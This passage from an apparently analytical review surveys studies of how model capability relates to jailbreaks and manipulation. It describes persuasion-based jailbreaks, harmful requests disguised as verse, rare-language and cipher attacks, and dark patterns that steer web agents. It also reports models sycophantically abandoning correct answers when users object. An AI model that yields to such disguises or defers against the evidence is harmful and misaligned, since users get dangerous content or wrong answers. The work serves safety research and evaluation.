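The overall effect was 16 points, compared with 39 for GPT-4o mini. Meincke and colleagues think that reasoning models are more resistant, but acknowledge that the earlier study also used an easier request, the insult. They chose substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, so that persuasion could make a difference. The results therefore don't show how often persuasion would work on a request that these models firmly refuse.

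Meincke and Shapiro also had to change their persuasion tactics, because the models sometimes recognised a tactic and named it in their reasoning. One wrote that the user was trying to butter it up. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), the two researchers say that compliance plummets when a model detects a tactic. An obvious deadline no longer worked, so they put the time pressure in a long list of dull technical details, where the models wouldn't recognise it as artificial.

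Better understanding seems to have helped the models see through a crude deadline, but it also let them infer urgency from a detail that a weaker model might have ignored. The 16-point effect comes from this subtler persuasion, so the newer models' advantage over GPT-4o mini against the original, cruder prompts may well be larger than the gap between the two averages.

### Giving up a correct answer

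When a user disputes a model's answer to a chemistry question, the model has to decide who is right, whereas a model that refuses to explain how to make a drug is following a rule. In a factual dispute, the model should sometimes change its answer. Researchers can therefore use these disputes to test whether a model distinguishes good arguments from bad ones, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

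Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions on professional subjects. If a model answered correctly, they argued for a plausible wrong answer, and if it answered wrongly, they argued for the right one. They made three arguments in a row and asked the question again after each. The arguments used evidence, logic, experts, institutions or emotion, or just repeated the claim. The table gives the results for eight of the models after the third argument, with the older version of each open model listed before the newer one:

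| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 51% | 85% | 34 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 43% | 71% | 96% | 25 points |
| Qwen2-7B | 40% | 68% | 85% | 17 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 24% | 73% | 88% | 15 points |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 32% | 83% | 95% | 11 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
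| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 97% | 99% | 2 points |

The last column, calculated from the unrounded figures, is a rough measure of discernment. A model that changed its answer after every objection would score zero, as would one that never changed it. The Llama models accepted nearly every objection. GPT-4o was the most discerning and the most accurate, though it abandoned half of its correct answers.

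Part of GPT-4o's lead may arise because fewer of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The questions have up to ten options, and a model that guesses correctly has no knowledge of the answer to help it resist persuasion. If the models guess at random among ten options when they don't know the answer, about 35% of Mistral v0.2's correct answers were lucky guesses, compared with 9% of GPT-4o's.

The newer version of each open model also gave up correct answers more often than the older one, although it was about as accurate or more accurate. Tan and colleagues see this as a trend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer agreement, so a model can learn to defer to users even as it becomes more knowledgeable.

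Other studies are more favourable to capable models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns models used for legal decisions, cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were less likely to accept an objection when their first answer was correct, and that persuasive objections tended to contain better reasoning. Yet confidence alone could outweigh the quality of an argument. A casual, confident objection changed the models' answers 84.5% of the time, sometimes correcting them and sometimes introducing errors.

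Researchers have also tried to train models to tell misleading arguments from valid corrections. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of replies in which the preferred one either rejected a misleading argument or accepted a valid correction. On multiple-choice questions about safety, the model's accuracy after misleading arguments rose from 4.21% to 76.54%. Neither training only on examples of resistance nor adding an instruction to be critical improved both resistance and openness to correction.

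The improvement shows that a small model can learn to resist bad arguments much more often without becoming more capable in general. But Tan and colleagues took the training and test questions from the same collections and used the same six kinds of appeal in both, mostly written by the same model. On the safety questions, Llama might also have learned to accept any argument for the safer-looking option. That habit would be useful, but it wouldn't help against a false claim about which booking form to use, where neither option looks dangerous.

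*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) extends this kind of test to models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and tries training them to recognise persuasive tactics. It also argues for recording when a model starts to yield, as well as whether it does. A model that yields at the first objection needs a different defence from one that yields only after a long argument.

### Advice from someone who stands to gain

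A listener who can't check a claim can still ask what the speaker stands to gain from it. Suppose half of all toasters are good. An independent reviewer recommends 90% of good toasters and 20% of bad ones, so a recommendation raises the chance that a toaster is good from 50% to 82%. A reviewer on commission recommends 95% of good toasters and 85% of bad ones, so that reviewer's recommendation raises the chance only to 53%.

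People seem to reason in roughly this way. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in AI agents, describes research in which a model of this kind best explained how much people rely on an adviser whose motives they have considered. However, it also notes that people aren't vigilant towards speakers who anticipate how a listener will interpret them and choose their words accordingly.

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025), Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested whether language models take a source's motives into account. In controlled experiments borrowed from cognitive science, the models discounted advice from biased sources much as people do. With sponsored online advertisements, which contain a lot of other information, the models' judgments were much further from what a rational calculation predicts. Drawing the models' attention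 to the advertiser's intentions and incentives brought their judgments considerably closer to that prediction.

This partly answers the question that Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance raised about AI. The models could take a source's interests into account, but in realistic material they often didn't do so unprompted. An agent comparing toasters for its user has many other details to attend to, and an advertiser can add more. A developer can easily include the reminder, but an attacker who pretends to be a disinterested colleague could still get past it.

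### When the attacker improves too

Most of these experiments keep the persuader's ability fixed. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues varied both the attacker and the target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They used 22 open models as attackers, after removing their safety training so they wouldn't refuse to take part, and 29 models as targets, which gave more than 600 pairs. They tested each pair on 50 harmful requests, using up to four attack methods, including a version of Zeng and colleagues' persuasive rewriting. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

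They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, the academic test from which Tan and colleagues also took their questions. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were generally harder to break. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two. If $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's scores, as fractions between 0 and 1, the gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

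and the typical fitted relation between the gap and the success rate $s$ was

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

This produces an S-shaped curve. Three invented match-ups show what it predicts:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 0.62 | 0.85 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 50% |

The same attacker that succeeds 31% of the time against the previous target succeeds only 5% of the time against the target that scores 0.85. But if a stronger attacker has become available in the meantime, it succeeds 50% of the time. A developer who tests each new model against the same old attacks would therefore record steady progress while users became less safe. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest models already in use whenever somebody releases a much stronger open model.

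Four early Llama models don't fit the curve. They were far more robust than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually heavy safety training. The Llama 2 models sometimes refused harmless requests too. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. These exceptions make it hard to say that ability itself protects the other targets, because more recent models tend to be more capable and may also have had better safety training. Panfilov and colleagues chose test scores partly because developers rarely disclose how much they spend on that training.

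It is also unclear why some models are better attackers than others. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, and less strongly with their scores on the science and engineering parts. All the correlations were high, because capable models do well in nearly every subject. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers use psychological insight, but they say that the correlation doesn't establish a cause and that a multiple-choice test doesn't directly measure persuasiveness. Persuasive rewriting wasn't the strongest of the four methods overall, although it did comparatively well against the more robust targets.

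Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to predict that human attackers, whom they gave a fixed score of 0.898, will succeed less often as models improve. The prediction assumes that today's attack methods remain representative. But people can switch to new methods, as Meincke and colleagues did when obvious deadlines stopped working, or have a capable model write their attacks.

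## Experiments that vary how well the model understands

Researchers can also keep a harmful request the same and change how hard it is to read, by putting it into verse, a less common language or a code. If a model is vulnerable because it understands the request, the request should stop working once the text is too hard for the model to read. But mismatched generalization, in which safety training doesn't extend to everything a model can understand, may make the model less likely to refuse difficult text that it can still read.

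### Requests in verse

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful requests in verse on 25 models from nine developers. The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, that used metaphor but still contained an explicit instruction. The poems got a harmful answer 62% of the time on average, ranging from 0% with GPT-5 nano to 100% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then had a model convert 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse, which raised the average success rate from 8% to 43%.

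The abstract gives the largest increase over prose as 18 times, but the introduction gives it as three times. The higher figure fits the results for Qwen3-Max, whose rate rose from 2.9% to 55.4%. Three times can't be the maximum, because even the average rate rose more than fivefold.

Bisconti and colleagues also report a "scale paradox", in which smaller models refused more often than larger ones from the same developer. They name the GPT-5, Claude and Grok families. The table lists the models in each family from smallest to largest, as far as their names indicate:

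| Model | Handwritten poems | Benchmark requests in prose | Same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 7.8% | 65.8% |
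| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 9.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90% | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65% | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50% | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 45% | 7.8% | 35.6% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.0% | 34.4% |

On the 20 handwritten poems, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 differed by only two. The converted requests are stronger evidence that the larger model is easier to manipulate. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to about 74 of the 1,200 poems and GPT-5 nano to about 18, although the two were almost equal when the requests were in prose. Haiku was also the safest Claude model in verse. But the Gemini models were only two points apart on the converted requests, and Qwen3-Max did worse than its smaller relative on one set of poems and better on the other. The larger gpt-oss model was clearly safer than the smaller one. Grok 4 was also clearly safer than Grok 4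 Fast, which contradicts the paper's claim about that family if Grok 4 Fast is the smaller model.

A model's developer mattered much more than its size. Converting the requests into verse raised the success rate by an average of 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models and 62 for DeepSeek's.

### Why a small model might resist a poem

Bisconti and colleagues suggest two explanations for the model families in which smaller models did better. A small model may not work out what the metaphors stand for and so miss the request, or it may refuse anything ambiguous or unusual. They present both as hypotheses that need more testing.

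The study's scoring doesn't distinguish a model that refuses anything odd from one that can't decode metaphor. A reply that discusses the poem's imagery as literature counts as safe, just like a refusal. All the poems in the study were harmful. Harmless poems would have been a useful control, because a model that refuses anything odd should refuse those too, while a model that can't decode metaphor should give answers that miss the point.

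Some independent evidence supports the first explanation. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell what follows from a sentence containing a metaphor, and the smaller models did little better than chance. A few solved examples improved their scores, though, so the task may have confused them as much as the metaphors did.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) supports the second explanation, using encoded text instead of verse. The models it tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, couldn't read two of the encodings at all and refused nearly everything written in them, harmful or harmless. Tülu-3-8B could mostly read another encoding, and there it refused harmful requests 46 percentage points more often than harmless ones. A model can therefore refuse a text as odd because it can't decode it.

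The pattern by size largely disappeared when the same group hid harmful requests in short stories. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates across 26 models of 71.8% for large models, 72.3% for medium ones and 66.4% for small ones. The paper gives the same overall average, 71.3%, for all 40 stories and for the ten most successful, so it is unclear how many stories these figures cover. The models that refused rarely identified the harmful content, so their refusals may have come from general caution. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) extends the tests to other literary and philosophical styles, and argues that the requests in the usual benchmarks are too explicit to show whether refusals generalise.

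### A refusal tied to wording

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) studies one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, to find out what makes the poems work. On the safety benchmark used in the first verse study, the model gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the requests in prose and 46.9% in verse.

The researchers took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests and changed one poetic feature at a time, such as rhyme, metre or imagery. They removed the feature from poems that had drawn harmful answers and added it to prose requests that the model had refused. On average, removing a feature and adding one each changed the outcome about 16% of the time. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 harmful answers into refusals, and adding it turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers.

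In those seven cases, rhyme wasn't the real cause. To make the prose rhyme, the researchers had replaced explicit words that usually make models refuse, so they tested vocabulary separately. Moving the explicit words from the prose into the poems changed the outcomes, but exchanging moderately neutral words did not. They concluded that no single poetic device is necessary or sufficient, and that the poems work by combining an unusual style with a lack of words that trigger a refusal.

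Thirty pairs is a small sample, and the paper gives no count for the vocabulary test. The 16% figure is also hard to interpret without a matched control, such as an equally extensive rewording that keeps the poetic feature. The rhyme result is still informative, because the researchers set out to change the sound of the text and found that the words mattered more.

They also measured the model's attention, using 72 numbers for each prompt to summarise how strongly Qwen3-14B drew on different kinds of words, and on punctuation, while writing the first 50 tokens of its answer. From these numbers, a simple classifier could tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. It could tell harmful answers from safe ones with only 67.3% accuracy for prose and 65.8% for verse, where guessing would be right about half the time.

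Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model recognises a poem well but that this recognition is largely separate from its detection of harm. The classifier relied heavily on punctuation, however, so the evidence for recognition may show only that a poem's layout affects attention, which is much less than understanding a metaphor. The weak result for harmful answers may also be due more to the measure than to the model. A refusal is normally well under way by the fiftieth token, so a detailed enough record of the model's activity ought to reveal it. Sorokoletova and colleagues suspect that the relevant processing happens outside the attention mechanism.

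The model's answers are better evidence that it understood. It gave harmful answers to 563 poems, which would have been very difficult if it hadn't grasped what they asked for. It refused most of the same requests in prose, so it had learned to refuse them in some form. But its refusals depended on the wording and failed on these poems, an example of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described.

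The poems therefore rely on the model's understanding, but better understanding doesn't necessarily make a model more vulnerable to them. Once a model can understand a poem, the outcome depends on whether it refuses requests because of their meaning or because they contain familiar words. GPT-5 probably reads verse at least as well as Qwen3-14B, yet it gave harmful answers to only about 6% of the converted poems.

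This account rests on one model, which the researchers chose because it was the largest their hardware could handle. They ran it with its reasoning mode off, and a model that can first restate the poem in plain words might recognise what it would otherwise miss. There is also some doubt about how much the verse itself contributed, because the instructions for converting the requests asked for a disguise as well as a poem. On a separate set of 20 hand-labelled matched pairs, Qwen3-14B gave 7 harmful answers to requests in verse and 6 to requests in prose. This set is too small to overturn the main result, but it suggests that the effect may depend a good deal on how someone writes the poem.

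### Languages the model knows less well

Translation can make a request harder for a model to read without deliberately disguising it. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 harmful questions using six kinds of persuasion, such as appeals to logic or authority, and translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. They tested the 7,200 translated prompts on five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. On average, the prompts succeeded 72% of the time in Hindi, 67% in Marathi, 66% in Bengali and 59% in Punjabi, compared with 66% for the English versions.

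Mondal and colleagues warn that a low rate may reflect weak proficiency instead of better safety training. Their more detailed scores show that this can take different forms:

| Model and language | Harmful answer | Hint or partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hindi | 72% | 13% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Punjabi | 65% | 31% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Hindi | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Punjabi | 64% | 16% | 20% |
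| Llama-3-Nanda-10B, Hindi | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| Llama-3-Nanda-10B, Punjabi | 23% | 22% | 55% |

Llama-3.1-8B refused less often in Punjabi than in Hindi. It still gave slightly fewer harmful answers, because more of its answers were incomplete. Nanda, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, refused more than half of the Punjabi prompts. This may be another case of a model refusing prompts it can't read well. But the scoring scale had no category for garbled or irrelevant replies, so some of the replies counted as refusals may have been misunderstandings.

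In a further test, the researchers kept a set of questions about illegal activity in Punjabi but told the model to answer in English. The success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. The questions were no easier to read, so the rate probably rose because the model could write fuller answers in English. In the three-factor formula, that would be better execution, not better reception. However, the test did not control for the extra instruction, which might itself have made the model more willing to answer.

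Proficiency can't fully explain the differences between languages. These models have presumably learned more from English than from Hindi, yet the Hindi prompts worked better, perhaps because safety training is also mostly in English. On questions about physical harm, two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini, gave harmful answers about 47% and 46% of the time across the four Indian languages, compared with an average of 72% for the original five. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers least often in Hindi (35%) and most often in Bengali (53%) and Punjabi (52%), almost the reverse of the pattern among the original models. This would make sense if GPT-4o mini could read all four languages but its safety training carried over best to Hindi.

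### Checking what the model understood

Mondal and colleagues inferred proficiency from the models' answers, whereas *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested comprehension separately by asking models to summarise each harmful request in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the requests written in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in four less common languages. In the main test, they gave harmful help in 64.3% of cases in English and 52.7% in the other languages.

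The fall in harmful help came from requests that the models hadn't understood. When a model understood a request in the less common language, it gave harmful help about as often as it did for the same request in English (71.0% against 67.9%). When it didn't understand the request, it gave harmful help less often than in English (53.7% against 63.8%). These figures exclude requests for copyrighted text.

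This is among the most direct evidence that poor comprehension can make a model look safer than it is. But the models still gave harmful help in over half the cases that they had failed to understand according to the summary test. The test may have missed partial understanding, or the models may have worked out more during the main task. The comparison also isn't randomised, so the requests that a model understands may differ from the others in ways that affect its answer. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes this problem in its own results. Translation changes which prompts the model understands, so looking only at the understood ones means comparing different sets of requests.

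In *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, models gave irrelevant or incoherent answers to harmless prompts more often in those languages than in English. Since there was nothing to refuse, these answers can't be a sign of caution.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that translating requests into rare languages got harmful answers from GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for common languages. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reported that asking for the answer in a cipher nearly doubled the attack's success rate, but only when the model understood the question.

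Plain translation has since become much less effective. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven commercial models from about 2024 and 2025 in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. With single translated requests, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, other researchers had reported a rate of 83.5% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski used only 47 requests, so their exact rates are uncertain, but the small sample can't explain such a large difference.

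Longer conversations still worked, and here the models were more vulnerable in the languages they knew best. Automated conversations succeeded 73% of the time in English and 69% in Afrikaans, but only 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa, where the models also produced more gibberish. When people carried on the conversations instead, success rose by 15 points in English and by 12 to 13 points in isiZulu and isiXhosa, where native speakers also corrected the translations. Marx and Dunaiski take the isiZulu and isiXhosa gains as confirmation that poor translation had been protecting the models. But the English conversations improved without any translation to correct, and the human attackers' ability to adapt to each reply might account for the whole improvement in all three languages.

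The scoring method can affect the measured success rate more than any of these differences. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored rare-language attacks on three models in three ways. A search for typical refusal phrases put the success rate at 92% to 100%, a trained classifier at 50% to 80%, and a language model acting as judge at 0% to 6%. A garbled answer contains no refusal phrase, so the first method can easily count it as a success. Without human labels, we can't tell which of the other two is more accurate.

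### One model, harder and harder text

Varying the difficulty of the text given to a single model keeps the model's training fixed. In *Three Minds, One Legend*, Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded requests and found that their success rate rose and then fell as decoding became harder. When the model could reason first, the peak was higher and occurred with harder encodings. McGuire's theory of persuasion describes a similar peak, but there the reader's ability varies instead of the message's difficulty. Moderately difficult text seems to be the most dangerous because the model can still decode it but is less likely to refuse it, and a model that can decode more faces a wider range of such text. Reasoning may still have helped Claude refuse the easiest requests, where it could easily see what the user wanted.

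## Agents on manipulative websites

A website can mislead an agent through its design, without orders or arguments. A shop can tick the insurance box in advance, list certain products first or hide the button that closes a pop-up. Designers developed these tricks, known as dark patterns, to steer people, and agents now encounter them too. In one study of such sites, larger models and longer reasoning made agents easier to manipulate, but in another they made agents harder to manipulate.

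### One trick per task

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested agents on 700 tasks, each containing a dark pattern. They created 600 of the tasks on artificial websites and took the other 100 from saved copies of real ones. In a typical task, the user asks for a bouquet and the site adds a vase to the order. The agent can always avoid the trick and still do what the user wants.

The researchers recorded whether the trick worked and, separately, whether the agent reached the user's goal. An agent that bought the right bouquet along with an unwanted vase counted under both headings. The results on the artificial websites were:

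| Agent | Trick worked | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 20.8% |
| o3, low effort | 59.6% | 36.5% |
| People | 31.0% | 81.0% |

The human participants were 200 recruits who had received no warning about dark patterns. In matched controls without dark patterns, every agent in the table completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and none ended up with the unwanted outcome, so the dark patterns caused the failures.

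Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The share of tricks that worked rose from 38.5% with 3 billion parameters to 73.7% with 72 billion. It also rose from 37.6% to 71.2% when they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for up to 16,384 tokens instead of 256. (The paper's detailed results give the starting figures as 43.8% for Qwen and 38.5% for Gemini.) o3's rate hardly changed, from 67.2% at low effort to 70.2% at high effort. The researchers concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns.

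### A shop with favourites

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) uses nine imitation marketplaces, including a general store, a food delivery service and a site for short-term lodging. In each of 52 tasks, the user states some requirements and preferences, and exactly one of about 70 products is the best on all of them. The marketplace promotes six other products, which the researchers picked at random, with sponsored slots, high rankings and discount badges, and for some products it shows part of the price only on the product page. Everything on the site is true, and the agent can find every relevant fact before it buys. The matched control has the same products, prices and facts without the promotion.

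Five models from different developers bought the best product in 78.6% of the control attempts and 17.3% of the attempts with promotion. They bought one of the six products the marketplace favoured in 1.3% of the control attempts and 62.8% of the attempts with promotion, so most of the failures with promotion were purchases of favoured products.

Li and colleagues then compared more models on the 20 tasks in the general store, with the promotion switched on. Luna, Terra and Sol are versions of GPT-5.6, from smallest to largest:

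| Model | Reasoning effort | Bought the best product | Bought a promoted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Low | 0.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Low | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5 | Low | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 11.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Low | 11.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 51.7% | 38.3% |
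| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 90.0% | 8.3% |

Even at low effort, Sol bought the best product in all 60 control attempts, so a lack of skill doesn't explain its failures with promotion. Its improvement with more reasoning is therefore good evidence that reasoning helped it resist the promotion.

That resistance disappeared in a much larger shop. The researchers gave Sol, at high effort, five tasks with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. In the control attempts, which had no promotion, it bought the best product 90.0% of the time. When the marketplace filled the first page with products it was promoting, Sol failed in all 50 attempts. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. The best product wasn't on the first page in the control attempts either, so Sol was able to search later pages and usually did so in those attempts.

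### Why the two studies disagree

Cuvin and colleagues drew their conclusion from models released in 2025. In the marketplaces, models of that age showed no benefit from size either, since all three sizes of GPT-5 failed every time. The gains appear only with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, both from 2026.

The two studies also use different tricks. Many of those in *DECEPTICON* involve false claims, confusing questions or extras added to the basket unasked, which an agent has to doubt, decode or notice. In *CAVEAT* the agent mostly has to keep looking. When Li and colleagues switched on one kind of promotion at a time, sponsored slots cut Sol's success at low effort from 100% to 63.3%, while claims of scarcity or popularity cut it only to 98.3%. Such claims were among the most effective tricks in *DECEPTICON*, where evidence of popularity worked on the six main agents between 60% and 94% of the time,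 compared with 18% for people. But the popularity claims in *DECEPTICON* could be invented, and its tasks sometimes asked only for the "best" product. If a page offers no better way to choose between two air fryers, picking the popular one may be reasonable. *CAVEAT* avoids this problem by stating what "best" means.

The measures can also lead to opposite conclusions. An agent that gets stuck on the home page looks safe if researchers count the tricks that worked, but performs very poorly if they count the best purchases. Moving from Luna to the larger Terra raises the rate of promoted purchases from 13.3% to 75.0%, which makes the agent far easier to manipulate by that measure, yet it does slightly better on best purchases. Li and colleagues attribute Luna's low rate of promoted purchases to a general inability to do the task.

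Sol, which is larger still, bought promoted products only 38.3% of the time, so the rate rises and then falls with size. The three-factor formula produces this pattern when the ability to act improves before resistance does. A study of only two models could have supported either side of the argument, depending on whether it compared Luna with Terra or Terra with Sol.

### Small agents that get nothing done

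The same problem may affect the size comparison in *DECEPTICON*. A rough check, which the paper doesn't make, is to divide the share of tricks that worked by the share of goals reached. With the headline figures, this ratio falls from 3.3 for Qwen at 3 billion parameters to 1.9 at 72 billion. For Gemini, it rises from 2.3 with little reasoning to 2.6 with a lot.

The detailed results include the settings in between, and they are less tidy. The last two columns here are calculations from the paper's figures:

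| Model | Trick worked | Goal reached | Tricks per completed task | Neither happened (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 43.8% | 11.7% | 3.7 | 44.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 58.8% | 11.5% | 5.1 | 29.7% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 23.2% | 3.1 | 4.2% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 73.7% | 38.6% | 1.9 | 0% |
| Gemini, 256 tokens | 38.5% | 16.4% | 2.3 | 45.1% |
| Gemini, 2,048 tokens | 57.7% | 38.5% | 1.5 | 3.8% |
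| Gemini, 16,384 tokens | 71.2% | 26.9% | 2.6 | 1.9% |

The ratio is a crude measure because the two outcomes can overlap. For the largest Qwen model, their rates add up to more than 112%, so it both reached the goal and fell for the trick in at least 12% of attempts. The last column is more useful, as it shows that the smallest Qwen model did neither in at least 44.5% of attempts. If it had got further, it would have had more chances to be fooled.

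Among the attempts in which the smallest model achieved either outcome, the trick worked at least 79% of the time. For the largest model, that share is between 74% and 100%, depending on how often both outcomes occurred in the same attempt. These figures are consistent with the larger model being more gullible, or being equally gullible but better at using websites.

The Gemini results support the researchers' conclusion more strongly. Raising the model's reasoning limit from 256 to 2,048 tokens seems mostly to have made it more competent. But when the limit rose from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, tricks worked more often and Gemini reached its goals less often, which greater competence can't explain. Something about the longer reasoning probably made Gemini easier to fool. However, this evidence comes from a single increase in one model's limit, and o3 showed no clear effect.

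Neither paper reports the matched controls for small models that would help settle the question. Cuvin and colleagues give controls for the six main agents, but not for the four Qwen sizes or the different reasoning limits. Li and colleagues give them for the five main models, but not for Luna, Terra, GPT-5 nano or GPT-5 mini. So Luna might have failed in an ordinary shop too, in which case part of the benefit of size in *CAVEAT* is also simply skill at the task.

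An appendix to *DECEPTICON* covers six other open models, apparently on 60 of the tasks. The two models that were tricked least often, in 23.3% of tasks each, failed outright in 65% and 70% of tasks. If an outright failure means that the model neither fell for the trick nor completed the task, as the totals suggest, then tricks worked in 67% to 78% of the remaining tasks for all six models, a much narrower range than the overall rates.

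### The same language model in different software

Another way to separate skill from understanding is to keep the language model fixed and change the software around it. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, did this with six agents that all ran on GPT-4o. They built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. A single pattern worked 41% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 12% for one agent to 72% for another:

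| Agent | Task done, deceived | Task failed, deceived | Task done, not deceived | Task failed, not deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 40.5% | 31.8% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| BrowserUse | 46.2% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| DoBrowser | 29.5% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 37.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7% | 25.8% | 12.9% | 55.7% |
| WebArena | 5.0% | 9.9% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| Agent-E | 8.3% | 3.8% | 21.6% | 66.3% |

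The agents that completed the most tasks were also the easiest to deceive. All of them used GPT-4o, so the model's command of language can't explain the difference, although each agent's software determines how much of a page GPT-4o receives. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts in which the three weakest agents had failed the task and avoided the trick. The agent avoided the trick on purpose in only a minority of these attempts, and in most it got stuck or gave up before the trick could take effect.

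Incompetence may not be the whole explanation. Among the tasks each agent completed, WebArena fell for the trick in only 22%, compared with 77% for BrowserUse. BrowserUse may really be more compliant. But a weak agent mostly completes easy tasks, and it may have been less likely to encounter the trick in those.

The researchers also ran three of the agents on other language models. Without dark patterns, the agents completed 65% to 69% of their tasks whichever model they used. With one pattern present, they fell for it an average of 65.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51.3% on GPT-4o, though the rates varied widely between particular pairings of agent and model. Models of similar skill can therefore differ in how easily a website steers them.

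### Missed, believed or misread

Whether better understanding would help depends on how the trick works. Cuvin and colleagues describe three common errors in the agents' written reasoning. In the first, the agent ignores the trick. For instance, it never mentions a donation that the site has added to the basket, and pays for it. This is an oversight, like leaving the insurance box ticked.

In the second, the agent trusts the site's claims. One agent compared two air fryers that both cost $882.90. The site listed one as reduced from $1,669.99, and the agent judged that one the better value. A model that didn't know what a former price implies would have had no reason to prefer it, so the tactic exploits understanding. The inference is reasonable if the old price is genuine, but the agent was wrong to take the seller's word for it.

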